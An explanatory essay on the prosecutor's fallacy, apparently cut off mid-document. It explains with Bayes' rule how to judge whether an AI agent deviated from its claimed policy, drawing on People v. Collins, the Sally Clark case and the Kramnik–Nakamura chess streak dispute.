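# The prosecutor's fallacy in judging whether an AI agent departed from its claimed policy

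## Why improbable actions do not give the probability of deviation

The prosecutor's fallacy is the error of concluding that an accused person is very probably guilty because the evidence would be very improbable if they were innocent. The probability of the evidence given innocence can differ greatly from the probability of innocence given the evidence. The error takes its name from criminal trials, but it can occur wherever people judge conduct from a record of events in which chance played a part, including the records that AI agents now produce in large numbers.

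An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that acts on someone's behalf, for example by placing orders, sending emails or editing files. Many agents choose their actions at random, with probabilities that the model learned in training, so two runs from the same starting point can end differently. A policy is the rule that sets those probabilities in each situation. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it, and the claimed policy is the one the operator says the agent follows. The agent deviated if something other than the claimed policy produced its actions, whether or not anyone intended it.

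Suppose an accuser alleges that an agent deviated from its claimed policy because the actions in its log were very improbable under that policy. The accuser has calculated how probable the actions were if the agent followed its policy, but the adjudicator, such as a judge or a platform, needs the probability that the agent deviated, given those actions. To calculate that, the adjudicator also needs to know how probable the same actions would have been if the agent had deviated, and how probable deviation was before anyone examined the log.

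This problem does not arise with a fixed rule. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) considers a firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before it is sent. One authenticated email sent without that approval contradicts the firm's claim that its agent complied, however many other emails were approved. A random policy, however, is consistent with any action to which it gives a probability above zero, so an action can be very improbable without contradicting the claim that the agent followed the policy. More people will soon have logs to argue over. Zhao notes that the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be built to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

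An auditor can sometimes avoid relying on probability by running the agent again. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) shows that a replay can match the record bit for bit, but only with the same model weights, a deterministic server, and an environment that restarts from the same random seed. If the model runs on a hosted service or the server is not deterministic, a replay gives only statistical corroboration. An accuser outside the operator's organisation will usually be limited to this weaker evidence.

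### Three probabilities

A hypothetical company uses an agent to collect quotes from suppliers. Under its claimed policy, the agent breaks ties between quotes at random, giving supplier X the order in 5% of tied cases. X won 5 of the 20 ties in the log, but the expected number under the policy is 1. A rival supplier suspects that someone has biased the agent towards X.

Real agents have buying frequencies of this sort. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI shopping agents in a mock online store, with eight products per category in shuffled positions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one particular fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, purchases shifted substantially between products, and the model went from favouring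 the bottom row of the page to favouring the top row. If an operator still quotes the old frequencies after such an update, its agent deviates from them, even though nobody intended to favour anyone.

Three numbers might describe the purchasing agent's log, and they are easy to confuse.

The probability of the exact log is the chance that the claimed policy would produce these 20 outcomes in this order. If the ties are independent, it is 0.05⁵ × 0.95¹⁵, or about 1 in 7 million.

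The p-value is the probability that an agent following the claimed policy would produce a result at least as extreme as the one in the log. The American Statistical Association's guidance, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), defines it similarly, in terms of a specified model and a summary of the data. The natural summary here is the number of orders that went to X. Under the claimed policy, the probability that X gets at least 5 of the 20 orders is about 0.26%.

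The posterior probability is the probability that the agent deviated, given both the evidence and what was known beforehand. It is the only one of the three probabilities that describes what the adjudicator has to decide.

The p-value of 0.26% is calculated by assuming that the agent followed its claimed policy, so it cannot also be the probability that the agent did so. An accuser who says "we are 99.7% certain that the agent deviated" is making the mistake that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) put first in their list of common errors in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, where they give this explanation. They also warn that a small p-value casts doubt on the whole set of assumptions behind it without identifying the faulty one. The rival supplier's figure of 0.26% depends on the 20 ties being independent. If the company had split one large purchase into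 five orders and sent them all to the same winner, X's five wins would amount to one. The figure also depends on the rival not having searched through hundreds of agents' logs for the strangest one.

Training gives limited protection against the misreading. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found it in every kind of group, from students to statisticians. In one of those studies, only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the probability that the hypothesis is true.

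### Every long log is improbable

The probability of the exact log is the most dramatic of the three figures and the least informative. It is the product of the probabilities of the agent's successive choices, and a product of many numbers below one shrinks quickly. If an agent writes 1,000 tokens (the word fragments from which language models build text) with an average uncertainty of one bit per token, the same as a fair coin toss, its output will have a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under its own policy, or roughly 1 in 10³⁰¹.

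Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a general result for language models: as an output grows longer, its negative log-probability per token converges to the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the distributions from which the model drew the tokens. A long output that the model generates in the ordinary way is therefore almost certain to have a very low, predictable probability.

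The conclusion does not depend on the round figure of one bit per token. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the "branching factor" of Llama models, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. One bit corresponds to a factor of 2. Models not yet trained as assistants had factors as high as 12 at the start of an output, and that training could lower the figure to 1.2. Even with a factor of 1.2 throughout, a typical 1,000-token output would have a probability of only about 1 in 10⁷⁹.

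In deductive logic, if a theory rules an event out and the event happens, the theory is false. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that no similar inference holds when a theory only makes the event very improbable. If the event happens, nothing yet follows about whether the theory is probable. For example, any sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but it would be absurd to count every possible sequence as evidence that the coin is unfair.

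It does not even follow that the theory has become less probable. Sober borrows an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A valet fetches one of two urns, the first with 2% white balls and the second with 0.0001%. A ball drawn from the urn he brought is white. That was improbable if he brought the first urn, but it is strong evidence that he did, because it was far more improbable if he brought the second.

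The probability of an exact log also cannot be used to rank logs by how suspicious they are. Under the purchasing agent's claimed policy, the most probable log of 1,000 ties is the one in which X never wins, and its probability is only 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 in 10²³. Yet that log should raise strong suspicion, because the policy would give X about 50 wins on average.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The exact log's probability lacks a comparison. To supply one, an accuser has to say how the agent would have behaved if it had deviated, which statisticians call an alternative hypothesis. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, quotes the statistician Joseph Berkson, who argued in 1942 that the definitive question about a rare event is whether some alternative would have made it relatively frequent.

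Given an alternative, the calculation is short, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

The prior odds are the odds of deviation before this evidence, and people often estimate them from the base rate, meaning how common deviation is among comparable operators. The Bayes factor, also known as the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the agent deviated in the stated way, divided by its probability if the agent did not deviate. The posterior odds are the odds of deviation after the evidence. Bayes' rule connects the three:

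posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of deviation given the evidence is P(evidence | deviation) × P(deviation) ÷ P(evidence). Replacing deviation with compliance gives the probability of compliance given the evidence. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels P(evidence) and gives the line above.

### The purchasing agent worked through

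Let the alternative be that the agent picks X in 25% of ties instead of 5%. There are 15,504 different orders in which 5 wins can fall among 20 ties, so the probabilities of exactly 5 wins are:

- under the claimed policy: 15,504 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95¹⁵, about 0.22%
- under the alternative: 15,504 × 0.25⁵ × 0.75¹⁵, about 20.2%

The second probability divided by the first is about 90. The factor of 15,504 appears in both and cancels, so the log of ties in their exact order gives the same Bayes factor as the count alone. We can also calculate it tie by tie. Each win for X is five times as probable under the alternative, so five wins give a factor of 3,125. Each of the fifteen ties that X lost is only 0.79 times as probable under the alternative, and together they reduce the 3,125 to about 90.

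Suppose, for the sake of example, that 1 purchasing agent in 1,000 deviates. The prior odds are then 1 to 999, and the posterior odds are 90 ÷ 999, or about 0.09. This gives a posterior probability of deviation of about 8%, compared with the accuser's figure of 99.7%.

Five wins in 20 are still evidence of deviation. They raise its probability from 0.1% to 8%, which may well justify a look at the agent's configuration, but the chance that the agent followed its claimed policy remains 92%.

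If anything, the 8% figure favors the accuser, because the alternative of 25% matches the observed 5 in 20 exactly and no other constant rate would give a larger Bayes factor. Anyone who picks the alternative after seeing the data can always choose one that fits well. Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) quotes Royall's extreme case, in which the top card of a shuffled deck turns out to be the ace of diamonds. That result is 52 times as probable if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds as it is if the deck is normal, and any other card would have favored a matching trick deck by the same factor. Royall accepted this, arguing that strong evidence for the trick deck over the normal one need not make anyone believe in the trick deck.

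A low prior offsets the large Bayes factor of a hypothesis chosen to fit the observation. If a trick deck consists of 52 copies of one card, there are 52 possible trick decks. If a cheat was equally likely to have brought any of them, the chance of drawing the ace of diamonds from the cheat's deck is 1 in 52, the same as from a normal deck, so the card is no evidence of cheating. Similarly, an accuser who says that somebody scripted the agent to produce exactly this log can claim an enormous Bayes factor, but must also accept an extremely small prior for that particular script.

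Even if the accuser could describe a deviation that was certain to give X exactly 5 wins in 20, this would not justify the 99.7% figure. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the posterior probability of deviation would still be only 31%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) states that when the base rate is far below the rate of false alarms, most of those flagged are innocent, however small the false-alarm rate looks on its own. Here the base rate is 0.1%, and agents that follow the policy produce this result 0.22% of the time.

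### The same example in counts of agents

None of this needs algebra. Imagine a million purchasing agents, each with 20 ties in its log.

| | Agents that deviate (X wins 25% of ties) | Agents that follow the claimed policy (X wins 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Agents with exactly 5 wins for X | 202 | 2,242 |

The accused agent is one of the 2,444 in the bottom row. Of these, 202 deviate, or about 8%. Deviating agents are about a hundred times more likely than the others to end up in that row, but there are so few of them overall that they are still a small minority in it.

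The accuser's 99.7% is the share of the 999,000 agents that follow the policy who give X fewer than 5 wins. The accuser wrongly applies it to the agents that give X at least 5 wins, a group it does not describe.

The bottom row counts only agents with exactly 5 wins, although the p-value covers 5 or more, because the adjudicator knows that X won exactly 5 times. Counting every agent with 5 or more wins would give about 585 deviating agents and 2,570 compliant ones, raising the share of deviators to 19%. That share would overstate the probability that X deviated, because the wider group includes agents with 6, 8 or 10 wins, which are much more suspicious. Colquhoun likewise argues that in scientific experiments, results more extreme than the one observed are irrelevant to interpreting it, because they did not happen.

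### When the two probabilities lie close together

The accuser's shortcut sometimes gives nearly the right answer, which may be part of why people still use it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent complied, given the evidence, equals the probability of the evidence, given compliance, multiplied by P(compliance) ÷ P(evidence). The two conditional probabilities are therefore equal when P(compliance) equals P(evidence). This is nearly true when the prior odds are even and deviation would almost certainly have produced the evidence, because P(compliance) and P(evidence) are then both about one half.

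Suppose that half of all purchasing agents deviate, and that every deviating agent gives X at least 5 wins in 20. If the adjudicator learns only that X won at least 5, the chance that the agent complied is 0.26%, the same as the p-value, so "99.7% certain" is correct. If half of agents still deviate but deviating agents choose X 25% of the time, then exactly 5 wins leave about a 1.1% chance that the agent complied, roughly four times the p-value.

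Colquhoun calculated how far the chance that a finding is false can exceed the p-value in a standard comparison of two groups. For a p-value close to 0.05 and a prior probability of one half that the effect is real, that chance is 6% if one counts all results at least as extreme as the one observed, and 26% if one counts only results like it. With a prior probability of 0.1, the 26% rises to 76%.

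*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) describes the fallacy as treating a Bayes factor as the posterior odds, which in effect sets the prior odds to one. In a case Cuellar analyzes, police found a zipper pull in a defendant's yard that was consistent with the victim's jacket. The Bayes factor was 101, close to the purchasing agent's 90. But about five million other pulls in the state would also have been consistent, and the posterior odds that this one came from the jacket were about 1 in 5 million. Cuellar guessed the number of non-matching pulls. The guess affects both the Bayes factor and the prior odds, but it cancels when they are multiplied.

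Treating the purchasing agent's Bayes factor of 90 as posterior odds would give a 99% probability of deviation. That figure would be correct only if half of all comparable agents had been deviating before anyone looked at a log, and the accuser would need evidence for that too.

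## Criminal trials where the error was made and named

The rival supplier's argument about the purchasing agent has the same form as one that prosecutors have used in court. The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968) is the best-known early ruling against that kind of argument.

### People v. Collins

In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Brooks saw a young woman with fair hair running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a mustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, a married couple who broadly fitted these descriptions and drove a yellow Lincoln. At the trial, Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen Malcolm, and the defence attacked the neighbour's identification of him.

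The prosecutor tried to fill the gap with arithmetic. A mathematics instructor explained to the jury that the probability of several independent events all happening is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then supplied the probabilities himself:

| Characteristic | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a mustache | 1 in 4 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
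| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

The product is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called his numbers conservative and suggested that the true figure was closer to one in a billion. The jury convicted both defendants. Malcolm appealed, and the court reversed his conviction because of several separate faults, and fixing one would not have fixed the others.

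No evidence supported the inputs. The instructor had testified that he could not give a probability for a car being yellow, and the court doubted that anyone could ever collect such figures, since nobody can list the cars and people that might have been at the scene. Someone accusing an AI agent is better off here, because the operator's claimed policy supplies the probabilities.

The characteristics were also not independent. When one event makes another more likely, the correct second factor is the probability of the second event given the first. The court noted that most men with beards also have mustaches. If all bearded men did, the factor of 1 in 4 would drop out and the product would be 1 in 3 million.

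Finally, the court held that even a correct figure would only have estimated how rare such couples were. It would not have shown which such couple had robbed Brooks, or whether the witnesses had described the robbers accurately.

In an appendix, the court assumed the prosecutor's figure of 1 in 12 million was correct and asked how likely it was that a second matching couple existed. If 12 million couples could have been at the scene, one would match on average. The chance that none matches is about 37%, that exactly one does is also about 37%, and that two or more do is about 26%. Because the witnesses had seen a matching couple, at least one must exist, so the chance that there is another is 26 ÷ (37 + 26), or roughly 41%.

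That figure depends on the number of couples, which the court admitted nobody could determine. With 3 million couples, the same formula gives only 12%. Mistaking the 41% for the probability that the Collinses were innocent would be a new version of the old error. If all 12 million couples are initially equally suspect, the prior odds against any one of them are about 12 million to 1. The description is 12 million times as probable for the guilty couple as for an innocent one, so the posterior odds are even, and the probability of guilt is 50%.

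The rest of the evidence would raise this figure. Janet's employer testified that Malcolm had picked Janet up nearby in a light yellow car at about the time of the robbery. The couple also gave conflicting accounts of where he got the $35 he used to pay traffic fines the next day. This evidence belongs in the prior odds, and it might have made a respectable case without multiplying any probabilities.

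### Sally Clark

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost her 11-week-old son Christopher in December 1996 and her 8-week-old son Harry in January 1998. In 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both, by a majority of 10 to 2. Most of the evidence was medical, and the experts disagreed about nearly all of it.

The paediatrician Roy Meadow, a prosecution witness, also gave the jury a statistic based on a large study of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), a label for sudden deaths of babies that remain unexplained after investigation. The study put the rate at 1 in 8,543 births in families with none of three risk factors (a smoker in the home, no earned income, and a mother under 27 with an earlier child). According to the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003), Meadow squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths in one family. He told the jury that two such deaths would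 happen by chance about once in a hundred years, and compared this to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National four years running and winning every time.

Two brothers' deaths can't be assumed independent in the way that horse races in different years can, because brothers share parents, genes and a home. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called the calculation invalid because unknown genetic or environmental factors might predispose some families to SIDS. Dawid explained in *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, written for Clark's appeal, that squaring the 1 in 8,543 risk works only if the second baby's risk stays the same after the first has died of SIDS.

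An invented example shows how large the error from squaring can be. Suppose that 1% of these low-risk families carry a hidden predisposition that gives each baby a 1 in 200 risk of SIDS, while the risk in the other families is about 1 in 14,800. The overall rate is still 1 in 8,543. But a family that has lost one baby to SIDS now has a 43% chance of being predisposed, and the risk to its next baby is about 1 in 460. About 1 in 3.9 million two-child families would lose both babies to SIDS, nearly 19 times as many as squaring gives.

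Estimates from real data support this. Joyce (2002), in *Beyond reasonable doubt*, reports a calculation by the mathematician Ray Hill that siblings of cot-death victims were 10 to 22 times more likely than average to die in the same way. Hill later lowered the estimate to 5 to 10 times.

### Weighing two rare explanations

Even if 1 in 73 million had been right, it would have been the probability that a family like the Clarks loses two babies to SIDS, not the probability that Clark was innocent, as some newspapers reported. The Royal Statistical Society objected that two murders might well be even less likely than two SIDS deaths, and that only the relative likelihood of the explanations matters.

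Dawid made the point by applying Meadow's SIDS calculation to murder. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classed as having been murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives about 1 in 2.15 billion for two murders in one family. By the reasoning used at the trial, the jury could have ruled out murder even more confidently than SIDS. Dawid did not offer this figure as a real estimate, because squaring is as invalid for murders as it is for SIDS deaths.

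Joyce attempted a more realistic comparison. She put the chance of two cot deaths in a family at about 1 in 100,000, using the rate for all families and allowing for the raised risk to a second child. For double murder she found almost no statistics. Mothers were known to kill fewer than 30 children a year, out of 650,000 births, a rate of 0.000046, and she divided this by ten to get 0.0000046 for two murders. If those are the only possible explanations, the probability that both deaths were natural is

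0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.0000046) ≈ 68%

Joyce called the result rough and ready. Sesardic (2007), in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, argues that the statisticians overstated SIDS and understated murder, because some killings are recorded as SIDS. SIDS is so much more common than recorded infant murder that if even 10% of SIDS cases were murders, the true murder rate would be more than double the recorded one. Just doubling Joyce's murder figure would reduce her 68% to 52%.

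A follow-up study of families who had already lost a baby suggests a higher share of natural deaths. Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes* reports that the study found 18 families with two SIDS deaths and two with probable covert double homicides. People can reasonably argue over whether the share of natural deaths is 50% or 90%, but both figures are far higher than 1 in 73 million.

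None of these figures includes the medical evidence, which could raise or lower the probability of murder. In Dawid's illustrative example, two SIDS deaths are three times as probable as two murders, so the odds of murder start at 1 to 3. If the medical signs are five times as probable after murder as after SIDS, the odds rise to 5 to 3, a 62.5% probability of murder.

Comparing only SIDS with murder leaves out other causes of death, such as infection. In 2000 the Court of Appeal accepted that the 1 in 73 million figure did not help to decide whether the deaths were natural, but dismissed Clark's appeal because it thought the other evidence overwhelming. It quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because the pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results showing bacteria in Harry's spinal fluid. One expert concluded from those results that an infection had probably killed Harry. The judges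 added that they would probably have allowed the appeal on the statistics alone if the lawyers had argued the point fully.

### How the fallacy got its name

Thompson and Schumann (1987) named the prosecutor's fallacy in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*. One of them had met an experienced deputy district attorney who thought that if a defendant shared the culprit's blood type and 10% of people had that type, subtraction gave a 90% probability of guilt. To show the error, Thompson and Schumann applied the same method to briefcases. If every lawyer owns a briefcase, and so does 10% of the overall population, the method makes any briefcase owner 90% likely to be a lawyer.

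They then ran two experiments to test whether other people reasoned this way. In the first, 144 undergraduates read about a man in a ski mask who robbed a liquor store. Police had arrested a suspect of the right height, weight and clothing near a bin that contained the mask and the money. The students estimated the probability that he was guilty, averaging 25%. They then read that the suspect's hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the mask, and estimated again.

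Half of the participants read that there was only a 2% chance the suspect's hair would match if he were innocent. The other half read that 2% of people had matching hair, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. The two groups gave different answers, although both versions described the same evidence.

| | "2% chance if innocent" | "2% of people, about 20,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Committed the prosecutor's fallacy | 16 of 72 (22%) | 3 of 72 (4%) |
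| Gave the match no weight | 6 of 72 (8%) | 12 of 72 (17%) |
| Average final estimate of guilt | 72% | 53% |

The difference in the top row is statistically significant, but the one below it is only marginally so. The counts are also rough, because Thompson and Schumann recorded a prosecutor's fallacy whenever a student answered exactly 98%, and a student who started with a 50% probability of guilt and applied Bayes' rule correctly would have given the same answer.

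Most students committed neither fallacy but adjusted their estimates too little. Their final estimates averaged 63%, whereas applying Bayes' rule to each student's own starting estimate gives an average of 93%.

In the second experiment, 73 undergraduates read about a murder in which the victim had wounded the killer. Blood at the scene was of a type found in 1 person in 100. A detective thought a bandaged neighbour was 10% likely to be guilty, then learned that the neighbour had this blood type. The students read an argument for each side, in varying order, and after each one said what the detective should think.

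In one study, 73 students judged two arguments about a blood match. The prosecution argued that there was only a 1% chance that the blood came from someone else, so the man was 99% likely to be guilty. The defence argued that about 2,000 people in a city of 200,000 had this blood type, so the match had very little relevance. About 29% of the students judged the prosecution's argument correct, and 68% judged the defence's correct. Sixteen students saw that both were wrong. When the students revised the detective's estimate, 3 gave an answer that fitted the prosecutor's fallacy at least once, and 48 left the estimate unchanged at least once.

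The participants were students answering alone, and a jury's discussion might correct such mistakes or spread them. Still, the results make it hard to predict which way a listener will err. A listener may overrate a match after hearing that it is very unlikely for an innocent person, or ignore it after hearing about the thousands of others who match.

### The defence attorney's fallacy

Thompson and Schumann called this second mistake the defence attorney's fallacy: treating a match as irrelevant because many other people would match too.

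The murder case shows why it is wrong. Imagine 1,000 people whom the detective has as much reason to suspect as the bandaged neighbour. With a prior of 10%, 100 of them are guilty and 900 are innocent. All 100 guilty people have the blood type, and so do about 9 of the innocent ones. So of the 109 people who match, 100 are guilty, or about 92%. The defence was right that about 2,000 people in the city had the blood type, but the detective had no reason to suspect nearly all of them.

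How badly each argument misleads depends on the prior:

| Probability of guilt before the match | Prosecutor's answer | Answer if the match is ignored | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 (anyone in the city) | 99% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% | 99% |

Without other evidence, the defence's figure of 1 in 2,000 is correct. Even then, the match makes guilt a hundred times more probable, so it is relevant.

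An operator could make the same mistake in defending the purchasing agent, by arguing that 5 wins in 20 for supplier X are irrelevant because many compliant agents would produce them too. But if the adjudicator already had other reasons to think deviation 10% likely, the Bayes factor of 90 would raise that probability to 91%.

### The fallacy in terms of likelihood ratios

For the blood type in the murder case, the usual definition of the prosecutor's fallacy and Cuellar's newer one describe almost the same wrong answer. Under the usual definition, people subtract 1% from 100% and get 99%. Under Cuellar's, they read the likelihood ratio of 100 as the posterior odds, which gives 99.01%.

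Unlike the older version, the newer one also covers the case where an expert compares both explanations properly and reports a correct likelihood ratio, but the listener goes wrong by leaving out the prior.

If Clark had murdered both babies, two deaths were certain. If she had not, the probability of two deaths was 1 in 73 million, according to the figure used at her trial. The likelihood ratio is therefore 73 million, and anyone who mistakes it for the posterior odds will think she was almost certainly guilty. On Dawid's deliberately crude estimate, however, the prior odds of a double murder are about 1 to 2.15 billion. Multiplying these prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of about 1 to 29, or a 3% probability of murder.

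Cuellar also recommends a different remedy, in which the expert reports only the likelihood ratio and leaves the prior to the people deciding the case. The older advice was for the expert to state the probability of innocence given the evidence. To do that, the expert must choose a prior, which means weighing the rest of the case, and that is the jury's job. However, lay people can find likelihood ratios hard to interpret.

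Neither definition protects against bad inputs. If an expert has multiplied the probabilities of events as if they were independent when they are not, the likelihood ratio will be wrong even if everyone interprets it correctly.

### One cause behind several odd actions

The risk of wrongly assuming independence is high with AI agents, because one change in software can affect everything an agent does afterwards. Suppose an agent that files expense claims would, under its claimed policy, open the administrator's settings page in 1 session out of 1,000, averaged over all the situations it meets. One week it opens that page in all four of its sessions. An accuser who treats the sessions as independent and multiplies the four probabilities gets 1 in a trillion.

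A software update to the expenses website had moved the upload form for receipts to the settings page. After such an update, an agent following its policy would look for the form there in about half of its sessions. Suppose that updates like this affect 1 week in 1,000, and that in other weeks the agent opens the settings page in 1 session out of 2,000. The overall rate is still about 1 in 1,000. But the probability that an agent following its policy opens the page in all four sessions in a week is about 1/1,000 × (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16,000, which is more than 60 million times the accuser's figure.

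If the update had changed the agent's own model instead, the agent might well have deviated. Multiplying the probabilities would still mislead, because all four sessions would reflect the same change. An accuser who claims that someone tampered with the agent repeatedly would have to check which versions of the model and the website were running at the time, then show that each odd action was still improbable given the ones before it.

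## A chess winning streak: choosing the evidence and choosing the prior

In November 2023 the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik drew attention to a run of 46 blitz games on Chess.com, with three minutes per player, in which the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had won 45 and drawn one. Chess programs now play far better than any human, and an online player could easily consult one in secret. Kramnik wrote that "everyone would find this interesting", and that some of Nakamura's performances had probabilities "way below one percent" (Svensen, 2024, *Professor Finds Nakamura's Winning Streaks Statistically Normal, Kramnik Dismisses It*). He did not say outright that Nakamura had cheated, but the chess world took his remarks as an accusation.

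This case is closer to an accusation against an AI agent than the criminal trials are. Nakamura's claimed policy is to play unaided. A player who follows that policy still wins some games and loses others, and ratings predict fairly well how often, so nobody has to invent the probabilities as the prosecutor did in *Collins*. The log also contains more than 57,000 games on one site, which is long enough for an accuser to select a streak from it. Kramnik picked out these 46 games because Nakamura had done so well in them, a problem that did not arise with the purchasing agent's 20 ties.

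### From the streak to a probability of cheating

Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, applied Bayes' rule to the streak. Nakamura's rating was about 366 points above his opponents' average. Under the Elo system, the usual rating system in chess, they took this to mean odds of 10^(366/400), or about 8.2 to 1, that he would win a given game, which is a probability of 0.8916. They counted the draw simply as a game he did not win, so the probability of the streak was

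46 × 0.8916⁴⁵ × 0.1084 ≈ 0.0286

They took the prior from a remark by another former world champion, Viswanathan Anand, that online cheating "must be 1 in 10,000". They also assumed a cheater would be certain to produce the streak. The prior odds are 10,000 to 1 in favour of innocence, and multiplying by 0.0286 gives posterior odds of 286 to 1, or a 99.65% chance that Nakamura did not cheat. Someone committing the prosecutor's fallacy would have put that chance at 2.86%.

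Assuming that a cheat would be certain to win exactly 45 games out of 46 favours Kramnik, because it makes the Bayes factor for cheating 1 ÷ 0.0286, or 35, the largest this streak could give. A real cheat might win all 46 games, or hold back a little and often win fewer than 45. No constant win rate gives exactly 45 wins more than 37% of the time, so for a cheat with a constant win rate the Bayes factor is at most 13, which raises the chance of innocence to at least 99.87%.

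Another of their inputs favours Nakamura by making his streak look more likely. They used 0.8916 as his probability of winning a game, but that figure is his expected score under the Elo formula, which counts a draw as half a win. His probability of winning outright was lower. Their 0.0286 also includes runs of 45 wins and a loss, a worse result than his. Rosenthal (2025), in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, treated wins and draws separately and used the ratings from each game. He put the probability of scoring at least 45.5 at 1 in 521, compared with Maharaj and colleagues' figure of about 1 in 35.

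### How much depends on the prior

Maharaj and colleagues recognised that Anand's figure might be too low, and repeated the calculation with a prior of 1 in 500. The table shows their two results, along with the results of the same method using a higher prior or Rosenthal's probability for the streak. All the calculations keep the assumption that a cheat would certainly produce the streak.

| Prior probability of cheating | Chance of innocence if the streak's probability is 0.0286 | Chance of innocence if it is 1 in 521 |
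|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.65% | 95% |
| 1 in 500 | 93.5% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 16% |

Both rows describe the same games. In the right-hand column, the player is very probably innocent if the prior is 1 in 10,000, but slightly more likely than not to have cheated if it is 1 in 500.

Anand's remark is weak evidence for the prior, because it was only one expert's impression and it's unclear what he was counting. In the headline that Maharaj and colleagues reproduce, he goes on to mention "millions of games", so he may have meant 1 game in 10,000 rather than 1 player in 10,000. An average for all online players may also be wrong for Nakamura. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers argues in Bayesian Spectacles' *A Chess Scandal Revisited II* that Nakamura's prior should be tiny, because he beats most opponents without help and getting caught cheating would ruin his career. This is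 reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about Nakamura's motives that Kramnik could dispute. Audits of comparable players or operators would give a firmer basis for the prior.

All the figures in the table also treat the 46 games as if they were the only ones Nakamura had played.

### Whether it matters how Kramnik chose the games

Nakamura objected that Kramnik had cherry-picked 46 games from more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues rejected this by appealing to the likelihood principle, under which the evidence in a data set depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the data. The reason someone stopped collecting data is therefore irrelevant under this principle.

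Suppose one person decides to toss a coin 12 times and gets 3 heads. Another decides to toss until the third head, which comes on the 12th toss. If they test whether the coin gives too few heads, their p-values differ (7.3% and 3.3%), because the two plans allow different extreme results. But the Bayes factor between any two rates of heads is the same for both people. Under the likelihood principle they have the same evidence, and most Bayesian statisticians would agree.

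Wagenmakers replied in Bayesian Spectacles' *A Chess Scandal Revisited* that using the principle to excuse cherry-picking is a category error. Both coin-tossers reported every toss they made, whereas Kramnik reported only the part of a long record that looked special. Wagenmakers suggested correcting this by either analysing all the data or including the search for a special stretch in the model.

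A coin example illustrates the second remedy. Suppose that a record of 10,000 tosses contains one run of exactly 12 heads and none longer, and an accuser says that somebody swapped in a two-headed coin for those 12 tosses. Considered alone, the 12 heads give a Bayes factor of 4,096, because a fair coin produces them with probability 1 in 4,096 and a two-headed coin always does. But before seeing the record, the accuser had no reason to expect the swap at that point, and it could have begun at any of 9,989 tosses. If each was equally likely, the Bayes factor for the whole record is 4,096 ÷ 9,989, or 0.41.

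So the run is now weak evidence against a swap. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, there are on average 2.4 places where 12 heads in a row begin, and this record has only one. The calculation uses only the probability of the full record under each hypothesis, so it obeys the likelihood principle. Maharaj and colleagues were right about the principle, but applying it to all the games supports Nakamura's objection.

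Kramnik replied to Wagenmakers that he had pointed to several streaks, not one. Wagenmakers accepted this and found it odd that Maharaj and colleagues had analysed only one of the streaks in Kramnik's table. But choosing several streaks does not remove the selection effect. If someone tosses a fair coin for long enough and keeps only the runs of five or more tails, every run they keep will look improbable. Earlier accusers in chess also relied on runs. Bobby Fischer claimed that Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov had prearranged every game of their 1985 title match, and Segal (2007), in *Chess, Chance and Conspiracy*, found that the only concrete published basis for the claim was a run of particular moves.

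### Where a streak ends, and what counts as one

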